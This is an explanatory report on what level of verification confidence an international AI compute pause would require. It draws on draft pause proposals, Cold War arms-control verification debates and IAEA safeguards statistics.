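# How much verification confidence an international AI compute pause requires

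## What verifying a compute pause means

A compute pause is an international agreement that temporarily stops or caps the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models above a set amount of computing power. Compute is the processing that AI chips do, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in the number of chips available. The draft agreements published since 2025 mostly centre on the United States and China, which do not trust each other, so they all need to address cheating.

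### Why compute is the thing to limit

A developer makes a model by training it. Chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the model's weights a little at each step. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference.

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes many chips at once. The chips can run the calculations within each step in parallel, but they have to share their results before the next step can start. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that a model with a trillion weights therefore has to fit in the combined memory of tens of thousands of chips that communicate as one system. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian, interviewed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*,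 put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months.

The total compute of a run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. A developer secretly using a tenth of the chips could therefore reach the same total by running them ten times as long, provided the chips have enough memory.

Chips also make a good target because they are physical. Anyone can copy an algorithm onto a memory stick, but a hundred thousand chips need a building and a lot of electricity, and their supply chain relies on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for the most advanced lithography machines. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, lists compute among the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing.

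*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, briefly describes what a pause would involve. States would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold. They would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips so that none went elsewhere, and restrict research that could undermine the regime, such as work on training spread across many sites. Inference on existing models would stay legal, which would keep the economic cost down but make inspection harder. Because data centers would still commonly run at full power, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing.

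Rival states would want all this verified because each would have an incentive to cheat, and a state that stops while its rival secretly carries on may lose its position for good. David (in Somerville) (2026) notes this incentive in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, and adds that with today's tools a pause would probably mean switching data centers off altogether. An honest state needs verification as much as a suspicious one does, because it has no other way to show that it is keeping its word. Fithian and his co-authors assume that each state wants to pause only if it can verify that the other is pausing too.

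### Three proposals

The strictest of the three comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could well cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover runs of a size developers have already reached, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept at a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the amount of chips that matches one Nvidia H100 in performance, and sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research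 on better algorithms, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year, which would steadily weaken a limit on compute alone. The halt has no end date and would last until the danger had passed, potentially decades.

Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is looser and more elaborate. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *AI 2040*, which lays it out as a year-by-year scenario. The United States and China strike a deal in 2029, take joint control of the supply of new chips, and track down the existing ones. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The chips then go to licensed data centers, called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors may inspect. Training continues there under a capability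 ceiling that both countries raise together, until they stop in the mid-2030s at models about as able as the top human geniuses. They hold off on superintelligence until 2040. Plan A is therefore only partly a compute pause, since it lets the amount of compute grow as long as the states coordinate, a choice that *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends. The same post ranks the collapse of the deal, which could happen without any secret cheating, as a bigger risk than a covert project.

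The third proposal, the "hardwired pause", would build the limit into the chips. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published it as a working paper in October 2026. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs and could also block any model that regulators had not approved. States would register and monitor the older chips, and phase them out as the new ones arrived. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, writing with the economist Barry Eichengreen in Mint, say such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Verification would be hardest in the early years, when there would still be many training-capable chips.

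No government has taken up any of these plans, and so far both the US and Chinese governments have refused to slow AI through regulation. When Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and other American executives called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, President Trump dismissed the risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping apparently agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents at their summit later that month, but Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time.

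### Monitoring, verification, enforcement

People often use "verification" for everything that happens after the signing, and this runs together jobs that can fail separately.

Monitoring is the collection of information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-tech version that states could start immediately, in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips, and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. Verification is a government's judgment, based on that information and anything else it knows, about whether the other party is complying. Suppose monitoring shows that a declared site has 300 fewer chips than last year. To verify compliance, the government must judge whether those chips burned out and were scrapped or were moved to an undeclared site.

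Enforcement is how states respond to a violation. In the MIRI draft, it begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the offender's AI development. Scher and colleagues state that methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. A state can defeat the agreement by expelling the inspectors and training openly, however good the monitoring is.

### The four outcomes of a check

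A check has four possible outcomes, because the verifying government either raises an alarm or does not, and the other state is either cheating or complying.

| | The other state is cheating | The other state is complying |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| No alarm | Missed violation | Correct clearance |

A missed violation lets the violator continue. A false alarm, such as one triggered by a cryptocurrency mine's high power use, can lead to sanctions against an innocent state or the collapse of a pause that was working. With the same evidence, a government can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. For example, if it treats every unusual power bill as a violation, it will miss few violations but make many false accusations.

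The detection probability is the chance that a violation produces an alarm. If an official promises that a verification system offers "90% confidence", meaning a 90% detection probability, that promise means almost nothing on its own.

A claim of 90% confidence in detecting violations needs to specify their size. According to the hardwired pause proposal, a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect, while hundreds of thousands of chips running for months would be very hard to hide. The detection probability presumably climbs from near zero to near one between those cases, so almost any system could claim 90% for some size of violation. The three proposals also disagree on what counts as a violation. Under the MIRI draft, a cluster of 17 H100s in an unregistered warehouse breaks the rules, whereas the hardwired pause proposal is concerned with fleets thousands of times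 larger.

The probability of detection also depends on the time allowed. If a system has the same chance each month of catching an ongoing violation, it needs a monthly chance of about 17.5% to reach 90% within one year, but less than 2% to reach 90% over a ten-year pause. Both standards can be described as "detecting cheating with 90% probability". But a system that just meets the first would catch a six-month training run, the upper end of Fithian's estimate for Astra, before it finished about 68% of the time, while one that just meets the second would do so about 11% of the time.

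A detection probability is informative only alongside the false alarm rate, which is how often the same system accuses states that comply. A government that accused its rival at random in nine years out of every ten would detect 90% of violations without any monitoring, but it would also accuse a compliant rival in nine years out of ten.

### Two meanings of "confidence"

Even when the size, the deadline and the false alarm rate are stated, "90% confidence" can mean two things that people easily confuse: the probability of an alarm if the state is cheating, or the probability that the state is cheating if there has been an alarm. Engineers can estimate the first by testing their equipment, for example with mock violations, but a president deciding whether to impose sanctions needs the second.

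The probability that a system detects a violation can differ widely from the probability that an accused state is guilty. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 hypothetical yearly reviews, the state under review is cheating. If the system catches 90% of violations and wrongly accuses 10% of complying states, it will raise 45 correct alarms, miss 5 violations, and raise 95 false alarms among the 950 honest cases. Since 45 of the 140 alarms are correct, the chance that an accused state is guilty is about 32%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would raise that chance to about 83% without changing the detection probability.

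In general, if d is the detection probability, f the false alarm rate and p the probability of cheating before anyone looks at the evidence, then

P(cheating given an alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

No instrument measures p, the probability that the rival is cheating before any monitoring evidence is considered, and two governments, or two factions in one legislature, can hold very different values in good faith. Under the system with the 10% false alarm rate, someone who starts out believing there is a 50% chance of cheating will put the chance at 90% after an alarm, while someone who started at 5% will put it at 32%. After a year without an alarm, the first person will still see a 10% chance of hidden cheating, and the second about 0.6%. They will disagree about whether the agreement is safe even with the same satellites and inspectors' reports, and better equipment will narrow the gap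 between their estimates without closing it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, has a section titled "How certain must the Verifier be of the Prover's compliance?", where the Prover is the state that must show it is complying. Governments have negotiated over a similar question before. According to *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections were also a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

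Nobody has yet settled the equivalent numbers for a compute pause: how large a violation the parties must be able to find, with what probability and how quickly they must find it, and how many false accusations they can tolerate. It is unclear whether a technical standard could provide these numbers or governments would have to choose them, as they tried to in 1963.

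## Adequate and effective verification in arms control

American officials have argued since the 1950s about how good treaty verification has to be. In the 1970s, US administrations called for "adequate" verification, meaning that the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration switched to "effective" verification in the 1980s and presented it as a stricter standard. Neither standard included a detection probability. Negotiators in the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s had bargained over a number, but it was the number of inspections.

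### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, after long bargaining, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The United States had first demanded the right to inspect every seismic event it could not identify, and later settled on 20 inspections a year. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace that figure to a plan to sample 20% of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, so it had some basis in seismology.

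In *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his 1985 book on verification for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Allan Krass describes how the United States lowered its demand for annual on-site inspections under a nuclear test ban to ten, then eight, then seven. Its secret fall-back position was six. The Soviet offer went from none to three, back to none in 1961, and up again to two or three. American negotiators insisted that the right number was a technical question, and Soviet negotiators that it was a political one.

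Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, treated the adequacy of verification as a technical question at a White House meeting on 18 February 1963. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), he expected about 60 suspicious events a year and thought that six, or eight to ten, inspections would give a high enough probability of ruling out "a significant test".

A simple calculation shows what the quotas would have bought. Suppose that inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test when they visit the site. A weapons programme usually needs several tests. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory thought that six or eight would turn a new fusion device into a weapon of limited effectiveness, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), which records a conversation between William Foster, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament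 Agency (ACDA), and John McCone, director of the CIA. Foster also hoped that intelligence could eliminate as many as half of the suspicious events before anyone had to inspect them. The chance of inspecting at least one secret test would then be:

| | 3 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One test among 60 events | 5% | 12% |
| Six tests among 60 events | 28% | 54% |
| Six tests among 30 events | 50% | 83% |

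Seismologists could supply the number of events, and the chance of catching a series of tests could then be calculated, but a government still had to decide whether a 54% chance was enough. Krass reports that a growing number of American experts thought three inspections would deter the Soviets. The real chances were lower than those in the table because inspectors could fail to find the right spot, as General Maxwell Taylor warned at the February meeting.

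Kennedy's advisers also disagreed about which violations mattered. Foster told McCone that the Soviets could probably get away with one small test, or maybe a few, but that a meaningful series would be discovered. McCone thought they could hide a whole series by planning carefully and spreading it over several locations, and that they would learn something useful from it. Burr and Montford report that McNamara argued the United States would run a greater risk without the treaty than with it.

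Even the gap between the two offers was partly accidental. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four inspections, and in December 1962 he accepted what he took to be an American offer. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and Kennedy told Khrushchev so in a letter published by the American Presidency Project. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the conversations had been informal, with no interpreter present. The United States lowered its demand to seven in February 1963, and in July Khrushchev withdrew his offer and refused all inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. A compromise on five inspections would not have removed that worry.

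### Adequate verification

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT, 1969–1979) dealt mainly with missile launchers, which are easier to observe than small underground explosions. After Moscow ruled out on-site inspection in 1970, the two sides relied on "national technical means", the satellites, radars and listening posts that each country operates for itself. According to *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), the Americans assumed that their systems could produce conclusive evidence of a violation, and that the Soviets could not hide a buildup long enough or well enough to threaten the strategic balance. They also assumed that the Soviets would not seriously try to cheat as long as they accepted both of these points.

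President Nixon told his SALT delegation to seek an adequately verifiable agreement, and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met the standard if US intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, or affected the strategic balance, in time for the United States to respond effectively.

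Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, made the best-known argument for this standard in his testimony on the SALT II treaty. He said the Soviets faced a "double bind". Cheating too small to be noticed would gain them nothing of military importance and still carry a political risk, and if they cheated enough to change the balance, the United States would find out in time to act.

Brown's argument works only if the smallest violation that matters is larger than the largest one that can stay hidden. That was plausible when each side had thousands of warheads. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had argued in 1961 that this margin would shrink as countries disarmed, so they would need more inspection as they kept fewer weapons. Ten secret warheads would matter much more to a country with 50 than to one with 5,000. Krass doubts that disarmament would go this way. Wiesner's model holds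 distrust constant as arsenals shrink, but Krass thinks countries that were really disarming would come to trust each other more. He accepts, however, that the model may be useful for particular numerical limits.

The standard left a lot to judgment. ACDA listed four things to consider: how hostile the parties were, how much risk a violation would pose, how easily the United States could respond, and what political benefits the treaty offered. It used these factors to defend the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has hardly any verification, arguing that biological weapons were of questionable use anyway. The CIA's archived paper *SALT II* likewise says that the United States does not need to detect "every nuance" of Soviet behaviour, but that monitoring should give warning of both a sudden mass deployment and less drastic trends that would show a Soviet intention to abandon the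 treaty.

In April 1979, after the United States had lost two listening posts in Iran, Brown said it would take about a year to regain the ability to verify SALT II adequately. The New York Times reported that he did not think the gap would be decisive, partly because the Soviets would need years to develop missiles that might violate the treaty.

Opponents mocked the word "adequate". One senator asked Brown how his wife would feel if he told her he had been "adequately faithful", and Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. McNamara had made the same point in 1963, that a treaty with some undetected cheating should be compared with no treaty at all.

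### Effective verification

The Reagan administration thought the SALT II provisions were not good enough and brought back the word "effective", which the Senate had rejected. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first ACDA director, said the United States would no longer limit itself to what satellites could check. It would first decide which limits were strategically significant and then design whatever measures were needed to verify them. Those measures should reveal real threats in time and make ambiguous situations less likely, because even a question the parties eventually resolve makes them more suspicious.

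*The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls this a more stringent test and associates it with on-site inspection. Yet the Reagan administration was relaxing its inspection demands as Dewey wrote. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which would eliminate a class of missiles, was nearly complete, and Gorbachev had accepted a worldwide ban in July 1987. On 24 August the administration dropped its demand for continuous monitoring of missile factories and limited short-notice inspections to a few declared facilities. The final treaty, signed that December, nevertheless placed monitors outside one missile plant in each country.

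Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator who advised Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was "effective" if the United States could detect any militarily significant breach of the treaty's limits in time to respond effectively and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. Secretary of State James Baker repeated this definition when he defended the START treaty on strategic weapons in 1992, and added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate danger.

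| Standard | What the United States must detect | By when | Further demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate (Nixon to Carter) | Cheating that poses a significant military risk or affects the strategic balance | In time to respond effectively | None |
| Effective (Rostow, early 1980s) | Violations that threaten US security | In a timely manner | Fewer ambiguous situations |
| Effective (Nitze, 1988) | Any militarily significant violation | In time to respond effectively | Deny the violator the benefit |
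| Effective (Baker, 1992) | Any militarily significant violation | In time to respond effectively | Deny the benefit, and detect patterns of marginal violations |

Nitze's definition is almost the same as the one it was supposed to improve on. Its requirement that the response deny the violator any benefit arguably adds nothing, because an effective response already does that. Baker's marginal violations resemble the trends in the CIA paper. None of the definitions gives a probability, unlike the numerical goals used in nuclear safeguards.

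Verification did become more rigorous in practice, since INF and START allowed on-site inspections and SALT had not. But the word "effective" did not require this, and mostly marked a break with the policies of the 1970s. The United States had wanted on-site inspection since the 1940s, and it got much more of it when Gorbachev agreed.

### Krass's case for a military standard

Two years before the INF Treaty, Krass had similarly called the distinction between adequate and effective verification little more than a semantic and symbolic device. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the SIPRI book, he argues more broadly that the only standard that can keep a verification system working is the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond appropriately.

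Krass argues for it mainly by showing what goes wrong with the alternatives. One is the legalistic approach, which treats a treaty as a contract and every breach of it as important. To catch every breach, a government has to monitor more closely and more widely, which inevitably produces more false alarms. Each false alarm strains relations and gives the treaty's opponents something to use against it. Krass also thinks the legalists are inconsistent, because contract law presumes innocence until someone proves a breach, but American legalists often presumed that the Soviets were cheating.

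Under a more extreme approach, which Krass calls metaphysical, the Soviets must prove that they are not cheating. Its motto was the analyst Amrom Katz's line, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass points out that this is true by definition and so provides no information about the Soviets. Although evidence can prove that a country has broken a treaty, no amount of evidence can prove that it has hidden nothing. In the 1950s, some American politicians took the lack of evidence of large Soviet missile deployments as a sign that deployment was imminent.

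Krass also describes a model in which a country moves a permitted number of missiles among many more shelters and opens some shelters at random so that satellites can count what is inside. An analyst who expects compliance and one who expects cheating can both find statistical support for their view in the same count.

Krass does not think the military standard leads to a number either. Engineers can calculate the probability that a network of seismographs will detect a nuclear test of a given size. But a government that wants assurance may demand 90%, while one that only wants to deter its rival may consider 30% enough. Krass says there is no objective answer to how high the probability should be, because it depends on how hostile the parties are and on how much a country would gain from a successful test or lose from a failed one.

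Brown gives an example of how a reasonable technical standard can fail politically. One proposal for banning the production of nuclear explosives would have counted verification as adequate if it had a reasonable probability of detecting secret production equal to 10% of the US stockpile over ten years. Under that standard, production equal to 1% of the stockpile could go undetected each year, which was enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons. Brown remarked that a president who accepted such a standard would probably end up on the front page of the New York Times.

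Krass thinks that when people with access to the same intelligence disagreed strongly about verification, they were often arguing about military doctrine. Some believed that nuclear weapons serve mainly to deter a nuclear attack. They could tolerate a fair amount of cheating, since a country that can still retaliate has little to fear from a rival with a few hundred extra warheads. Others believed that even a small nuclear advantage could be used to coerce, so they worried about any violation, however small.

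Verification could also give officials a respectable reason to oppose a treaty they disliked for other reasons. Gerard Smith, the chief SALT I negotiator, wrote that Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles, a condition Nixon must have known the Soviets would probably refuse. Reagan officials said that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and many of them opposed any such ban. Three administrations reported excellent compliance with SALT, and the next one rejected the agreement on the same evidence.

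Krass's standard leaves the argument about doctrine open, because people still have to decide what counts as militarily significant. He considers this an advantage. If politicians disagree about what nuclear weapons are for, he would rather they debate that than the resolution of satellite cameras.

### Small violations

Critics of the SALT standard worried about violations too small to matter individually. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warns that these could add up and alter the military balance, and that the Soviets would exploit relaxed monitoring as far as they could. By 1976, for instance, they were late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers, although they admitted the delay before the United States raised it. In a paper filed as the CIA's *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, another critic accused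 successive administrations of tolerating Soviet violations and even hiding them.

The most important case in the Heritage paper involved an ambiguous treaty limit rather than hidden cheating. SALT I allowed the Soviets to enlarge their missile silos by 10 to 15%, without making clear whether this applied to one dimension or both. A silo that is 15% longer and 15% wider has about 52% more volume. The Soviets then replaced a missile of 69 cubic meters with one of about 100. American intelligence saw this, but the United States had defined a "heavy" missile only in a unilateral statement that Moscow had never accepted. A clearer treaty might have helped where better monitoring could not.

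Perry raises a harder problem for the military standard. A slow, small and ambiguous violation is difficult to detect, and a democracy that detects it may not be able to act. The president would have to persuade Congress to pay for an arms buildup on the basis of doubtful evidence, some of which might reveal secret sources. By the time the evidence was clear, the Soviets might already have developed a new missile and partly deployed it, and being caught then might do them little harm. Detection "in time to respond" therefore has to allow for the time a government needs to become convinced.

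Legalists also argued that tolerating small breaches weakens the treaty itself, because a country that does so loses the credibility to object to large ones. Dewey's main example is the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory, but this one was 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inward. It went undetected for about 18 months because American intelligence was not looking there. The United States complained to the joint commission that handled compliance questions, with minimal results according to Dewey, and the Soviet Union faced almost no penalty.

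Krass replies that verification was never going to prevent this kind of testing of limits. He wants experts from both sides to deal with ambiguities and technical breaches quietly in a joint commission, and governments to make public accusations only if that fails. He thinks a government that uses verification to demonstrate resolve will eventually destroy the system. The commission had some successes. In 1973 the United States noticed about 150 new silos of an unfamiliar design, which the Soviets said were launch control facilities. The United States accepted this explanation in 1977, after further discussions and a review of its intelligence.

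Later events gave the critics a good deal of support. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty and agreed to tear it down. Years of public complaint had not destroyed the agreement and may have helped to enforce it. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme in violation of the convention that ACDA had thought safe to leave almost unverified. Both cases count against ignoring a violation because it looks militarily unimportant at first, though neither shows that the United States should have treated all violations alike. Baker's clause about patterns of marginal violations was therefore a sensible amendment.

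### New START and the end of the INF Treaty

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the Senate that Russia would not be able to cheat or break out of the treaty in a militarily significant way. He based this on the verification system and on the survivability and flexibility of American forces. A country whose forces can survive an attack can tolerate larger undetected violations, so part of Gates's confidence came from those forces rather than from monitoring.

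Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, concluded that the United States could not reliably verify the same treaty. Only ten inspections a year could check the number of warheads on missiles, and he calculated that they would sample 2 to 3% of the Russian force. The dispute between Gates and Bond, like the one in 1963, was mainly about whether the sampling rate was enough, rather than about the rate itself. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

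Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. The State Department reported in early 2023 that this refusal violated the treaty. It also said that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2022, but it had high confidence that there had been no large-scale violation. Legalists and followers of Krass could both have cited the report to support their positions.

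The United States detected the violation that ended the INF Treaty. In 2014 it accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and after five years of fruitless complaints the United States withdrew. Detecting a violation in time to respond therefore does not guarantee that any available response will save the treaty.

### A political settlement within technical limits

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher draws a general lesson from this record in her history of nuclear verification. As Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, summarised it in War on the Rocks in August 2026, monitoring capability does not by itself determine what counts as adequate verification. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, because people can measure the detection limits of instruments, the costs of evasion and the rate of false alarms. Politicians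 decide how much risk to accept within that range.

Daley illustrates this with a trick called cavity decoupling. Setting off a nuclear device in a large enough underground cavity weakens the seismic signal, so a test might go unnoticed. The effect was real, but its usefulness depended on the geology, on whether anyone could dig such a cavity unobserved, and on what other traces the explosion would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and said that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult the trick was and what would happen to a country caught using it. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for verification followed from the science.

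He expects the same fight over AI. His test case is an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other side monitor it. Opponents could dispute how large a violation the system must detect, how quickly it must do so, and how it should count a run spread over several sites. Some of these challenges will expose real defects, but others will be what Daley calls killer amendments "masquerading as engineering requirements". The advantage will go to whoever can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement can't be verified.

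A political judgment about whether verification is adequate must still take into account the system's actual chance of detecting a violation. If that chance is 12%, negotiation cannot raise it to 90%, and a government that accepts the system should know that it is accepting 12%. Daley also does not think that AI negotiators can simply adopt the military standard from SALT. Brown's double bind relied on two large and roughly equal arsenals, whereas an AI lead might become a lasting monopoly, so it is much less clear that small violations of a compute pause would be harmless.

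Daley proposes settling as many of the technical questions as possible before anyone needs the answers for a political fight. Experts would agree in advance on which methods of cheating to test, disclose who funds them, have others repeat the tests, and publish the results with their uncertainty, while keeping sensitive methods secret. More inspection would not always help, since the access that reassures one state can expose the other's secrets. As a precedent, he cites the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long process, and suggests short rounds of testing that each country could begin on its own.

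## The detection probabilities used in nuclear safeguards

Unlike the Cold War negotiators, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has set numerical goals for the probability of detection. It inspects civilian nuclear plants, mostly in countries that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its inspections and audits, called safeguards, are meant to detect whether a country has diverted nuclear material, meaning taken it out of peaceful use to make bombs or for unknown purposes. The IAEA's goals are the closest thing there is to a technical standard for how likely detection has to be.

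### The four parameters

The model safeguards agreement for NPT members, from the early 1970s, gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. To plan inspections that meet this objective, the IAEA needs four numbers, which its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel, needs more enrichment before it can go into a bomb, so its significant quantity is larger, at 75 kg of uranium-235.

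The detection time is how long inspectors have to notice a diversion. It depends on the conversion time, the time a country would need to turn the diverted material into metal bomb parts. The IAEA assumes the country has already built and tested everything else it needs. The IAEA's inspection criteria set a timeliness goal for each kind of material, which determines how often inspectors visit.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
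|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg or 25 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection probability is the chance that inspectors will identify the diversion of one significant quantity. The IAEA sets it at low (20%), medium (50%) or high (90%). According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the level depends on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection, and is higher for material that could go straight into a weapon. The IAEA plans many of its checks to a level much lower than 90%.

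The false alarm probability is the chance that the statistics will show material missing when nobody has taken any. The IAEA generally sets it at about 1%, because inspectors have to investigate every discrepancy.

### Where the numbers came from

The model agreement did not say how much material was "significant" or how soon was "timely". That job went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts that the group worked for several years, settled on the four parameters, and proposed values for them in 1977. The group carefully described these values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms.

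American papers from the same months suggest why nobody wanted the numbers to be binding. In October 1977 the State Department sent its embassies proposed goals for the IAEA. It wanted a 95 to 99% chance of detecting the diversion of a bomb's worth of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a year, 90% for low-enriched uranium, and a false alarm rate of 1 to 5%. In *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles as Detailed in State Cable*, Shea and Smith (1978) told the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the numbers came mainly from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and were based on "no formal study or analyses". The administration saw them as desirable goals that the IAEA could not yet reach.

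The NRC's staff objected that some combinations of detection probability and false alarm rate might be virtually unachievable, and that nobody had worked out what measuring equipment each would require. They saw no reason for the detection probability to be 90% for low-enriched uranium but 95% for plutonium. They doubted that the plutonium goal was achievable in any country with a reprocessing plant (which extracts plutonium from spent fuel) that handled 100 tons or more a year. They also worried that people might take a goal of 8 kg to mean that smaller thefts did not matter, and that impractical goals would discredit goal-setting itself.

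These objections were to the American proposal, not the advisory group's. But the IAEA today uses the amounts in the American proposal (8 kg, 25 kg and 75 kg), and the proposed detection probabilities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were higher than the IAEA's present top level of 90%. If the goals had been requirements, the IAEA would have broken its own rules at every large plutonium plant, even if the owner was honest. As guidelines, they helped inspectors plan and showed where the IAEA needed more money or better instruments.

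### How many containers to check

Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they measure a random sample. Suppose a store has 1,000 sealed containers, each recorded as holding 160 grams of plutonium. To get 8 kg, a country would have to empty 50 of them and leave the records unchanged. The inspectors succeed if they open at least one of the 50.

If they check n of the N containers, any particular empty one has a chance of 1 − n/N of being left alone. The chance that all d empty containers escape is then about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of a miss that the inspectors are willing to tolerate, and solving for n gives the IAEA's sampling formula:

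n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

This is the calculation behind the test-ban inspection quotas run backwards: it starts from a detection probability and finds the number of inspections. For the store of 1,000 containers it gives the following, to the nearest whole number (the IAEA always rounds up):

| Detection probability | Checks needed if 50 containers are empty | Checks needed if 5 are empty |
|---|---|---|
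| 20% | 4 | 44 |
| 50% | 14 | 129 |
| 90% | 45 | 369 |
| 99% | 88 | 602 |

With 50 empty containers, raising the detection probability from 50% to 90% roughly triples the work, and raising it from 90% to 99% doubles it. The number of empty containers matters even more. If each container held 1.6 kg, a country would need to empty only five to take 8 kg, and inspectors would have to open more than a third of the store to have a 90% chance of finding one. That share does not depend on the size of the store. With 10,000 of these larger containers, inspectors would need about 3,690 checks to have the same chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg.

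The formula slightly overstates the inspection work because inspectors never open the same container twice. The IAEA's statistical manual (1982) gives a more exact version. It also treats the amount to be detected and the tolerated chance of a miss as inputs, which planners have to get from another source. A government can therefore use the formula to calculate that a 99% chance of detection takes twice as much inspection work as a 90% chance, but it can't use the formula to decide which it needs.

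It also assumes that an inspector who picks a falsified container will notice that material is missing. This is easy if the container is empty but harder if only a small amount is gone. A country could take a small amount from each of many containers and hope that inspectors can't distinguish the losses from measurement error. Inspectors therefore use several methods, from quick checks that find empty containers to slow, precise measurements that find small shortfalls. The IAEA calculates the detection probability for many ways of spreading the removals across containers and reports the lowest.

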